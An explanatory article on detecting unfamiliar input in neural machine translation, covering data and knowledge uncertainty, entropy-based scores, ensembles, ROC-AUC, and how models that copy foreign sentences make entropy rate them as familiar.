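# Detecting unfamiliar text in neural machine translation: data uncertainty, knowledge uncertainty and the copying problem

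## Translation models, unfamiliar text and two kinds of uncertainty

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on source sentences paired with their translations. The network produces an output for any text it receives. An English-to-German model given a French sentence, or English words in random order, still produces a string of words, which may show no sign that the input was unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call text out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution, or familiar, if it is of the same kind. A system that can recognise unfamiliar sentences can pass them to a human translator, which is the use Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) had in mind in *Wat zei je?*. The usual way to detect such sentences is to look for signs of uncertainty in the probabilities that the model computes as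 it translates.

### How a translation model produces a sentence

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most dedicated translation models have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The best-known design is the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The encoder turns the source tokens into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A special token marks the end of the sentence.

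Write x for the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of a translation y. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A model translating "The committee postponed the vote yesterday" into German might give "Der" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "hat" a probability of 0.5 after "Der Ausschuss", and every other word a probability close to 1, given the words before it. If each German word is one token, the translation "Der Ausschuss hat die Abstimmung gestern verschoben" then has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the human translation, given the source and the preceding tokens in that translation.

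Much translation is now done with general-purpose large language models, which also generate text token by token. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to that year's main translation competition built entirely on such models. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (2026), large language models mostly outscored a conventional neural system, although the smaller ones scored lower than it when translating from English into French. However, much of the research on detecting unfamiliar text used dedicated encoder-decoder models trained on a single language pair.

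### A vocabulary that two languages share

A vocabulary of whole words always has gaps, since new names and compounds keep appearing. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addresses this by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression method. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, for a set number of merges. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words as several pieces. The paper's toy example learns its merges from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

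One can learn the merges separately for each language, or once on the text of both languages together. Sennrich and colleagues pointed out that the joint version splits a name the same way on both sides, which makes it easier for the model to learn the mapping between them. Joint vocabularies became common. The English-German model of Vaswani and colleagues had one of about 37,000 tokens, and Malinin and Gales (2020) used one of 40,000 in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, the central study of unfamiliar text in translation.

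Subword vocabularies make unfamiliar text harder to detect. An English-German model splits a French sentence into letters and fragments that are nearly all in its vocabulary, so a detector can't rely on unknown words. Xiao and colleagues chose Dutch as the unfamiliar input for a German-English model because Dutch and German share so many word forms. The decoder also uses the same tokens as the encoder, so it can reproduce a foreign sentence piece by piece, which is known as copying.

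### Beam search and ensembles

With 40,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁹² possible outputs of twenty tokens, too many for any system to score. Beam search, the standard shortcut, keeps a fixed number k of the most probable partial translations at each step, extends each with every possible next token, and again keeps the best k. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, mostly used k = 5 and ranked candidates by log-probability adjusted for length, since each additional token lowers a translation's probability. A wider beam examines more possibilities, but beyond a certain width the translations often get worse, which *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) lists among the method's known limitations.

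An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. Malinin and Gales trained ten Transformers for English to German and another ten for English to French. The models in each group used the same training data and differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Averaging the ten predictions improves translation slightly. The English-German ensemble scored 30.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, while a single model scored 28.8. To spot unfamiliar text, one looks at how the ten predictions differ.

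### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, up to p_K, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

This formula uses natural logarithms, so entropy is measured in nats. If only two tokens are possible at some step and each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one token is certain. If all the tokens in a vocabulary of 40,000 were equally likely, the entropy would be 10.6 nats.

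Entropy does not depend on which outcome is correct. A model that puts 0.99 on a wrong token can have the same entropy as one that puts 0.99 on the right token.

One can also calculate entropy for a whole translation by summing over every possible output sentence. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so Malinin and Gales estimated it from the few translations that beam search returns. They also divided by length, because long sentences can otherwise have higher entropy than short ones just because they are longer.

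### An ambiguous English sentence and a French one

The sentence about the committee has at least four good German translations:

- Der Ausschuss hat die Abstimmung gestern verschoben.
- Gestern hat der Ausschuss die Abstimmung verschoben.
- Der Ausschuss vertagte gestern die Abstimmung.
- Die Abstimmung wurde gestern vom Ausschuss verschoben.

A very good model might give each of them a probability of 0.25. Its entropy over whole sentences would then be ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Most of this comes from the first word, where "Der" has a probability of 0.5 and "Gestern" and "Die" have 0.25 each, for an entropy of 1.04. The remaining 0.35 comes from the choice between "hat" and "vertagte", which arises in half the cases. More training would not lower this entropy, because the model has already learned everything it can about this sentence. Uncertainty that comes from the task itself is called data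 uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty.

Translation has a great deal of data uncertainty. Ott and colleagues explain that a translator can be more or less literal, choose the active or the passive, and in some languages leave out small words. The source may also lack information the translation needs. "My friend called" doesn't show whether the German should have "Freund" or "Freundin". An ordinary translation model has to divide its probability among all the valid versions, as *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) points out, so a spread-out prediction is the normal result of good training. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) measured this variety by how many edits separate different people's answers for the same sentence. Translations differed much more than corrections of ungrammatical sentences did, and longer sentences varied more in both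 tasks.

Even a good translation model can spread its predictions widely on familiar sentences. When Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 sample translations per sentence from a strong English-French model, the samples together covered only 24.9% of the total probability. Some of this spread was error, since they also found that the model distributed probability too widely over sentences. Still, professional translators judged its translations to be roughly on a par with the human references.

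The English-German model might also be given a French sentence, such as "Le comité a reporté le vote hier". This sentence is no more ambiguous than the English version, and anyone who knows French and German can translate it. The model has difficulty because it has not been properly trained on French. Suitable training examples would remove the difficulty, so this kind of uncertainty is called knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

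Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a coin and a Swahili word. Someone who has to say whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether "kichwa" means head or tail, may well answer fifty-fifty both times. The two answers have the same entropy. A dictionary settles the question about the word, while nothing short of perfect knowledge of the physics would settle the one about the coin. (The boundary is less firm than the example suggests, and *Machine Learning* (2025) records some variation in how people use the terms.)

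A single probability distribution cannot show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it, but comparing the predictions of several models can. Xiao and colleagues explain that many different parameter settings may fit a network's training data equally well and still give widely different predictions for other kinds of data. The models in an ensemble should therefore agree where the training data determine the answer, and may disagree elsewhere.

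Suppose an ensemble of two models is choosing between two tokens. In one case, both models give each token a probability of 0.5. In another, one model gives the first token 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. In both cases, the averaged prediction is 0.5 for each token, with an entropy of 0.69. This entropy is the total uncertainty, which combines data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. Telling the cases apart requires measuring how much the two models' predictions disagree.

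### Scoring inputs and judging the scores

A detector gives each input x a score u(x), with higher values meant to signal unfamiliar text, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold t. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states this rule for detectors of this type in general. The score might be total uncertainty, a measure of disagreement, or something else.

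To test a detector, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and check whether the scores separate them. Malinin and Gales used a standard set of 3,003 English news sentences as the familiar text. Their unfamiliar sets included transcripts of audiobooks, the same news sentences with the tokens in random order, and the French and German versions of the news. Their English-German model produces German but had never received it as input. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and Xiao and colleagues also tried a milder change, giving European Parliament proceedings to a model trained on news commentary.

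Accuracy is a poor measure for such a test, because if one sentence in a hundred is foreign, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which set out the standard way of testing, therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC-AUC. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

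For example, suppose three familiar sentences score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two foreign ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The foreign sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one foreign and one familiar sentence, so the ROC-AUC is 83%. Perfect separation gives 100% and random scores give 50%.

A ROC-AUC below 50% means that foreign sentences tend to score lower than ordinary ones. If the two foreign sentences had scored 0.1 and 0.3, they would have scored higher in only one of the six pairs, a ROC-AUC of 17%. Any threshold would then flag a larger share of the ordinary sentences than of the foreign ones. Reversing the score would raise the ROC-AUC to 83%, but a reversed score detects all unfamiliar text only if every kind scores low. In the experiments of Malinin and Gales, total uncertainty was lower for French than for ordinary English but higher for scrambled English, so the reversed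 score would have caught the French and missed the scrambled sentences.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs and still do well if it is more confident about familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was higher still, and ranking inputs by confidence gave a ROC-AUC of 90%. The same method scored 95% at detecting product reviews with a network that judged whether film reviews were favourable. It scored only 61% at detecting blog posts with a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, which blog posts resemble fairly closely.

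Success in such tasks is weak evidence that the same approach will work for translation. A handwritten digit normally has one right label, so high uncertainty about it is a fair sign that something is wrong, but a translation model can be uncertain even about ordinary sentences. The committee sentence had an entropy of 1.39 nats even though the imagined model could translate it well. Suppose the model copies the French sentence instead of translating it, giving the copy a probability of 0.97 and a single alternative 0.03. The entropy is then about 0.13 nats. A threshold of 1 nat would flag the English sentence and miss the French one, and any threshold low enough to catch the French sentence would also flag the English one. Detecting unfamiliar text therefore requires a score that stays low when a sentence merely has several good translations and rises when the model's training has not covered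 it.

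## How translation models learn to copy their input

Ott and colleagues discovered the copying problem while investigating why wider beams give worse translations. They sampled translations of a few test sentences from an English-French model and plotted each sample's probability against its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference. For one sentence, about the first nine episodes of a series, a cluster of samples had extremely high probability but hardly any overlap with the French reference. In these samples, the model had copied the English source almost word for word, and the researchers traced this copying to its training data.

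### Copies in the training data

Translation models need millions of sentence pairs, so developers often supplement careful human translations with pairs collected automatically from the web. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) point out in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* that bilingual websites often leave menus, copyright notices or whole passages untranslated. A sentence can then be paired with itself. They checked 200 pairs from a raw German-English web corpus by hand. In 4%, the two sides were identical, and in another 20%, both sides were in the same language.

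Ott and colleagues also counted near-copies. They called a pair a copy if at least half of the distinct words in its two sentences, excluding punctuation and numbers, occurred in both. In two standard corpora, one English-German and one English-French, 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs were copies. The smaller corpus has 4.5 million pairs, so even 1.1% of it would be about 50,000 copies. The definition occasionally counts a correct translation as a copy. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) that nine of the 3,003 human references in an English-German test set overlapped with their source by more than half.

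### An improbable start and a nearly certain continuation

Ott and colleagues measured the average probability that their English-French model gave each successive token when the output simply repeated the source. The first token had a very low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the training data. After three copied tokens, the probability that the next token would also be copied was almost 1, probably because a French translation rarely opens with three English words from the source unless the whole sentence is a copy.

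An invented example with a twenty-token sentence shows this effect. If the first copied token has a probability of 0.01, the next two 0.7 each and the other seventeen 0.99 each, the whole copy has a probability of about 0.004. A good twenty-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.75 has a probability of about 0.003. The copy is therefore the more probable output, even though its first token is much less probable than the translation's.

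At width 1, beam search keeps only the most probable first token, so it usually discards the copy. At width 20, it has a fair chance of keeping a first token with a probability of 0.01. If the copy stays in the beam for the next two steps, it loses almost none of its probability from then on, while the other candidates in the example lose a quarter of theirs with every token.

The measured rates fit this account. The English-French model copied 2.6% of sentences at width 1, 2.9% at width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20. Even the lowest rate is above the share of copies in the training data. (Some copies can begin at width 1 because the first source word is a name, which is also the right first word of the translation.)

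A translation model can produce too many copies even when neither the model nor the search is at fault. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes a model that fits its training data perfectly, with copies making up 1% of the data. If a sentence has more than 100 equally probable translations, each has a probability below 1%, so the copy is the most probable output. When Ott and colleagues drew random samples from their models instead of searching for the most probable output, full and partial copies together appeared about as often as copies did in the training data. The models had learned roughly the right amount of copying, and the search for a probable output made copies more frequent.

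### Adding copies to clean data

To test whether copies in the training data cause copies in the output, rather than only correlating with them, Ott and colleagues took about 270,000 sentence pairs of news commentary that contained no copies. They replaced a random share of the German sentences with their English sources and trained English-German models on the result. Replacing 1% lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at beam width 20. Replacing 10% more than halved the score at every width except 1.

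Khayrallah and Koehn ran a similar test on German-to-English translation, adding copied German sentences to a clean corpus. They also trained a statistical system, the older kind that assembles translations from a table of phrases.

| Copies added, as a share of the clean corpus | BLEU, neural system | BLEU, statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
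| 20% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

With 20% added, 60% of the neural system's outputs were exact copies of the source, while the statistical systems copied one sentence at most. The effect occurs in several kinds of neural network. Khayrallah and Koehn found it in recurrent networks, Ott and colleagues in convolutional ones, and Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, in Transformers. In the Transformer experiments, beam search copied about half of the test sentences when about 10% of the training pairs were copies.

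Khayrallah and Koehn also added pairs with the same English sentence on both sides, which lowered the German-English system's score by at most half a point. The system could evidently learn from these pairs and still translate German. Whether a model copies therefore depends on the input, which matters when it receives sentences in a language it wasn't meant to handle as input.

### Words that a model should copy

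Some copying is correct, because names and many numbers stay the same in translation. In *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, Knowles and Koehn (2018) estimated that translators had copied 2% to 3% of the words in two fairly clean English-German corpora. A model has to learn from examples which words to copy.

Knowles and Koehn tested what their models had learned by inserting different words into the same sentences. One cue for copying was the preceding words. In the English-German training data, a proper noun was copied 91% of the time after "thank Mrs" but only 15% of the time after "Republic of". The model followed such patterns even for words it had learned to translate. It rendered "Mrs June" as "Frau June", although "June" was almost always translated in the training data.

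The form of a word also affected how often it was copied. The researchers took 118 proper nouns that never occurred in the training data and put them into many different contexts. The English-German model copied them 82% of the time with their normal capitalization, 94% in all capitals and 40% in lower case. It also copied words more often when the subword vocabulary split them into more pieces, but the German-English model did not show this pattern.

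### Why a foreign sentence might trigger copying

These findings suggest an explanation for the copied French and German sentences that Malinin and Gales noticed in their English-German models' output. Like unknown names, most words in "Le comité a reporté le vote hier" have no German translation that the model has learned, and a vocabulary built from English and German will tend to split them into many pieces. That alone would not explain a whole copied sentence, since Knowles and Koehn's model copied fewer than half of the lowercase unknown words. But if the first few tokens are copied, the pattern that Ott and colleagues measured could lead the model to copy the rest.

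It is still a conjecture that these steps combine in this way for French, although experiments on familiar languages support the individual steps. Some evidence suggests that copying is a general skill rather than a memory of particular sentences. In *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), models trained partly on copied text had no difficulty copying sentences they had not seen in training. Models may copy German input for a more direct reason. Web corpora contain pairs with German on both sides, and an English-German model trained on them could learn to leave German unchanged.

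The closest thing to a direct test comes from multilingual models. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, trained models to translate between English and five other languages, then tested them on language pairs absent from the training data, such as French to German. Many outputs were in the wrong language, and often they were copies of the input. One model returned "Tout semble s'être bien passé" unchanged. In 5.8% of the training sentence pairs, the target text was in the wrong language, mainly that of the source. Removing these pairs cut the share of wrong-language outputs from 20.6% to 7.0% in one model, so the noise was one cause of the problem.

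The shared vocabulary also contributed. For French to German, the models put around 39% of their probability on tokens outside the German vocabulary, whereas for language pairs seen in training they put nearly all of it on tokens from the correct language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that languages with more similar vocabularies had higher rates of wrong-language output. Both studies tested models trained on all the languages involved, and both counted translations into a third language along with copies. Their results therefore support this explanation of why an English-German model copies French, but do not settle it.

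Models do not always copy input in an unfamiliar language. When Xiao and colleagues drew several translations of each Dutch sentence from their German-English model, the translations differed widely, and some were close to nonsense. A model that copied its input would have produced nearly the same output each time. It is unknown why some models copy and others produce inconsistent translations, although differences in the amount of copied text in their training data are an obvious candidate.

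### Pretrained and general-purpose models

Many later translation systems start from a model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. A common form of this pretraining hides some words of a sentence and trains the model to reproduce the whole sentence, so most of the output is a copy of the input. Liu and colleagues compared an English-German system that started from such a model, mBART, with one trained from scratch. After 100 steps of translation training, the pretrained system still copied 89% of its words, while the other copied none. By the end of training, 10.8% of the pretrained system's output words were copies, compared with 9.3% for the other system and 8.5% in the human references. Of the words each system copied, 28% were errors for the pretrained system and 17% for the other. The pretrained system still translated better, with a BLEU score of 29.4 against 28.3.

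Copying can also arise without paired data, in unsupervised systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages. As Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) explain in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, the model translates a sentence and then trains on the reverse task, with its own translation as the input and the original as the output. If that translation is a copy of the original, this step trains the model to copy. Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, linked the problem to this step and reduced copying by penalising intermediate translations in the wrong language.

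Large language models still sometimes leave text untranslated. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites a comparison across 100 translation directions in which their severe failures were mostly output in the wrong language, superfluous text and failed attempts to translate. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. When translating English sentences into Chinese, it gave unfaithful output, which includes repeating the source, for 19% of them. The researchers identified components of the model's internal activity that help start a translation. Amplifying one component cut the rate to 10%, and switching off a group in one layer raised it by 48 percentage points. Some failures in this model seem to come from not starting the translation, which is a different mechanism from learning to copy from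 training pairs whose target repeats the source.

Stronger models also copy source text, but in smaller pieces. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested translation between artificial languages and found that leaving source words unchanged was one of the main types of error made by OpenAI's GPT-5. These were single words, so they provide little evidence of how often such a model would copy an entire sentence.

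### Ways to reduce copying

The most direct remedy is to clean the training data. Ott and colleagues used a model trained on clean news commentary to score the 5.9 million pairs of an English-German corpus, and kept the 4 million with the best scores. This removed much of the loss in translation quality from wide beams. They also tried discarding any finished translation that overlapped with its source by half or more. Together, the two measures raised the best BLEU score by 0.5.

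Changing the vocabulary can also reduce wrong-language output. Wang and colleagues blocked every token that did not occur in the target language's training text, which reduced wrong-language output from 20.6% to 7.2%. Combining this with data cleaning reduced the rate to 3.1%, with no loss on language pairs the model had trained on. Blocking cannot prevent all copying, because languages with the same alphabet share letters and many word fragments. Chen and colleagues instead built a vocabulary in which languages share fewer tokens, which reduced the average wrong-language rate over 90 language pairs from 29% to 8%.

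Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a set of random samples from the model, often 100, and picks the one most similar on average to the rest, rather than searching for the most probable output. Different translations of a sentence share many words, but a copy resembles only other copies, so its average similarity is low unless copies make up most of the sample. When about 10% of the training data consisted of copies, Müller and Sennrich found that this method copied fewer than 10% of sentences, compared with about 50% for beam search. However, it did not beat beam search on familiar text, and they acknowledged that copies are easy to remove from the training data.

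Liu and colleagues proposed a milder rule for pretrained systems. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every token that also occurs in the source, except punctuation and the end marker, by a fixed number. A factor of 0.7 cut the share of copied words that were wrong from 28% to 17% on news and barely slowed the system. On software texts, where many terms should stay untranslated, the best factor was 1.2, which encourages copying.

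## Why entropy rates copied sentences as safe

Ott and colleagues found that once a model has copied a few source tokens, it keeps copying with near certainty, so its entropy is close to zero for most of a copied sentence. Entropy is higher when the model translates an ordinary sentence, because it has more choices.

### A worked example with one model

Suppose an English-German model is translating a familiar sentence and reaches a word with four good translations. It gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy at that step is

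−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats

The same model then receives a French sentence and starts to copy it. Partway through, it gives the next French token a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is now

−(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17 nats

The familiar word therefore has more than seven times the entropy of the copied one, even though the model translates only the familiar word correctly.

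A detector needs one score for the whole sentence, usually the average entropy per token. Suppose the translation of the familiar sentence has 20 tokens, and eight of them involve a choice like the one above. At the other twelve steps, the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.11 nats. The average over all 20 tokens is 0.58 nats.

The French copy also has 20 tokens. Its beginning is uncertain, because the model has little idea how to translate the sentence and copying is still improbable. If the first token has an entropy of 3 nats, the next two have 1 nat each, and the remaining 17 have 0.17 each, the average is 0.39 nats. The French sentence therefore looks safer than the English one, even though its first token is the most uncertain in either sentence.

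Another common score uses the probability of the output itself. For an output y of L tokens, it is

−(1/L) ln P(y | x)

This is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the output. (Raising e to this power gives the perplexity, a better-known quantity that puts sentences in the same order.) It ignores how the model divided the remaining probability among the tokens it did not choose. In the example, let the familiar translation use the most probable token at every step, and give the first three copied tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The two scores then compare as follows:

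| Output | Average entropy per token | Average negative log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the familiar sentence, 20 tokens | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Copy of the French sentence, 20 tokens | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Copy of a shorter French sentence, 5 tokens | 1.07 | 0.62 |

The long copy scores lower than the familiar translation on both measures. The five-token copy starts the same way but scores higher than the familiar translation, because it has only two nearly certain tokens to offset the uncertain start. Averaging therefore makes copying harder to detect in long sentences. A subword vocabulary may make this worse by splitting foreign words into many pieces, each of which is another easy token to copy.

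Averaging an ensemble's predictions does not solve this. If five models give the next French token a probability of 0.99 and another five give it 0.95, the average is 0.97, the same as in the example. Total uncertainty is the entropy of this averaged prediction, so it is low whenever most of the models copy.

### The tests of Malinin and Gales

Malinin and Gales measured how far this happens in practice. For each language pair, they trained ten Transformers of the larger of the two sizes that Vaswani and colleagues had described. They used training data released for the 2017 edition of an annual translation competition for English to German, and for the 2014 edition for English to French. The familiar text was newstest2014, the English news sentences described earlier.

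The unfamiliar sets were the audiobook transcripts, the scrambled news, and the news in French and German. The English-German models normally produce German, so French is a third language for them. The reverse is true for the English-French models.

The ten models' predictions were averaged at each step of the best translation that beam search found. The entropy of each averaged prediction was then calculated, and these entropies were averaged over the tokens. The next table gives the ROC-AUC for the English-German ensemble alongside the average results for a single model from *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021), which used the same kinds of unfamiliar text.

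| Unfamiliar input | Entropy, ensemble of ten | Entropy, average single model |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook transcripts | 65.7% | 73.7% |
| Scrambled English | 82.2% | 80.7% |
| German | 39.8% | 32.8% |
| French | 26.4% | 27.1% |

Entropy detected scrambled text fairly well. The model can translate the individual words, but their order does little to narrow down what should come next, so its predictions are spread over many possible words. Audiobook transcripts were harder to tell from news.

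French and German input reversed the ranking. A French sentence had lower entropy than an ordinary English one in almost three out of four pairs. The English-French ensemble did even worse with German input, scoring 12.4%.

The single-model results rule out averaging ten models' predictions as the cause of the reversal. The score for French was about the same with one model as with ten, and the score for German was lower with one. Single-model scores for French had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, but even a model two standard deviations above the average would have scored below 40%.

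These results fit the copying explanation, and Malinin and Gales had seen their models copy French and German input, but this does not prove that copying caused the low entropy. A foreign sentence changes both the encoder's input and the decoder's output, and unfamiliar input might make the model overconfident regardless of what it writes. Separating the effect of copying from the effect of unfamiliar input requires controlling the output.

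### Forcing the output

In an appendix, Malinin and Gales fed the decoder a fixed output, one token at a time, instead of letting it build on its own tokens, and recorded the entropy at each step. This let them pair inputs with outputs that would seldom or never occur together in ordinary use. They compared the entropy for each pairing with that of ordinary translation.

| Model | Input | Forced output | ROC-AUC of entropy |
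|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | German | The same German sentence | 22.4% |
| English-German | English | The same English sentence | 62.2% |
| English-French | French | The same French sentence | 28.8% |
| English-French | English | The same English sentence | 39.4% |

Entropy still ranked foreign sentences as safer than ordinary English when the forced output was a copy of the input. When the researchers paired foreign input with an output that was not a copy, the ROC-AUC rose to 98% or more. The input was foreign in both cases, so the model's confidence depends on whether the output repeats the input.

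The English-French result for English input also supports this, because it shows that a copy can have low entropy even when the input is familiar. The source was ordinary English, which the models knew well, and only the output was abnormal. Entropy was still lower for the copy than for a proper translation in about 61% of pairs.

The test identifies the cause of the reversed ranking, but the 98% figure does not show how well entropy would work if a model stopped copying. The models would probably never have produced the forced outputs, and a badly fitting output makes each following token hard to predict. A model that could not copy French would write something else to which it assigned fairly high probability, and its entropy might be only a little above normal.

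The table also shows that copies in the target language are more misleading than copies in the source language, although the paper's text says the reverse. For the English-German models, forced German copies scored 22.4% and forced English copies 62.2%. The English-French models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 28.8% for French copies and 39.4% for English copies.

A likely reason is that a decoder trained to write German can predict the next token of a German copy both by repeating the source and by using what it has learned about which German words follow each other. In an English copy, that knowledge of German helps little and may even favour a switch to German. Any training pairs with German on both sides would make German copies even easier to predict.

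In ordinary decoding, by contrast, the English-German ensemble had lower entropy on French than on German. This is consistent with the forced results because entropy in ordinary decoding also depends on how often the models copy. Inputs that the models copy some of the time with very high confidence can have a higher ROC-AUC than inputs they copy nearly every time with slightly less confidence.

The ROC-AUC gives a rough estimate of how often the English-German models copied German sentences. The ROC-AUC of a mixed set is the average of the ROC-AUCs of its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose that the copied sentences scored 22.4%, like the forced copies, and that the rest scored 98%. About 77% of the sentences would then have to be copies to give the observed 39.8%. If the rest scored only 60%, the share would be about 54%. The estimate is loose because the sentences that a model copies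 in ordinary decoding are probably the easiest for it to copy, and these may score below 22.4%.

### When ordinary ambiguity hides a shift

Entropy separated the audiobook transcripts from news only modestly because news sentences themselves differ greatly in how many good translations they have. The resulting variation in entropy can be larger than the rise that a new kind of text brings. Copying does not explain this result, since the transcripts were in English and the models could translate them.

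A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the scores of familiar sentences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and that unfamiliar text raises every score by an amount δ. The ROC-AUC is then

Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a rise of 0.1 nats and a standard deviation of 0.3, the ROC-AUC is 59%, not far above guessing. If familiar sentences varied by only 0.05 nats, the same rise would give 92%. The unfamiliar text has the same effect on the model in both cases, but the detector can see it only if familiar scores are close together.

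*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* suggests a similar explanation for the weakness of entropy in translation. It compares translation with image recognition, where the gap between total uncertainty and disagreement among models was much smaller. The image classifier tested chose among 1,000 labels, while the translation model chose among 40,000 tokens at every step and could combine them into a vast number of sentences. The translation model's entropy might therefore be high even when the input was familiar.

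The same problem affects scores based on the output's probability. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained an English-French Transformer and plotted its perplexity on familiar text and on several other kinds of English, and the curves overlapped heavily. Perplexity had a ROC-AUC of 66% on translations of the Koran, 63% on Reddit comments, and about 50% on two sets of news discussions.

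On four other sets, it scored well below 50%: 39% on legal texts, 36% on medical texts, 36% on film subtitles and 34% on texts about information technology. All the input was English, so a reversed ranking does not prove that a model is copying foreign sentences. Software messages and subtitles are often short and formulaic, so they may have fewer plausible translations than news sentences. Ren and colleagues also found that the legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other set did, which makes them less unfamiliar than their label suggests. Results vary between models, and perplexity did better on several of these sets in the tests reported in *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026).

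A model can also be confidently wrong without copying or translating anything. Ren and colleagues trained a second model to summarise BBC articles and gave it articles from other publishers. A common failure on articles from the American broadcaster CNN was the output "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity scored only 42% on a set of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, meaning that it rated them as less uncertain than the BBC articles. A memorised stock sentence could lower perplexity in much the same way as a copied one, because each word makes the next easy to predict.

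Newer language models have the same problem on tasks with several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on questions with one correct answer and questions with several. When several answers were correct, the uncertainty scores for the model's correct responses were higher and overlapped more with the scores for its wrong ones.

By contrast, when the question itself was ambiguous, the model often settled on one interpretation and answered it with low uncertainty. A translation model could likewise always translate "friend" in "My friend called" as "Freund", the masculine German form. Its entropy would be low even though the source doesn't specify the friend's sex. Entropy is therefore an imperfect measure of data uncertainty too, since it reflects only the alternatives the model gives probability to.

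Developers can remedy copying by removing copies from the training data, but this does not help with ordinary ambiguity, where a sentence has several good translations. Removing that variety would make the model worse at representing the task.

### Why speech recognition escapes copying

Malinin and Gales also applied these uncertainty measures to speech recognition models trained to transcribe English audiobooks. Like translation models, these models write text one token at a time, but they cannot copy their input, because it is sound and their output is text. Given speech in a foreign language, they have to find English letters or word pieces that fit the sounds, and no easy pattern makes every later token nearly certain.

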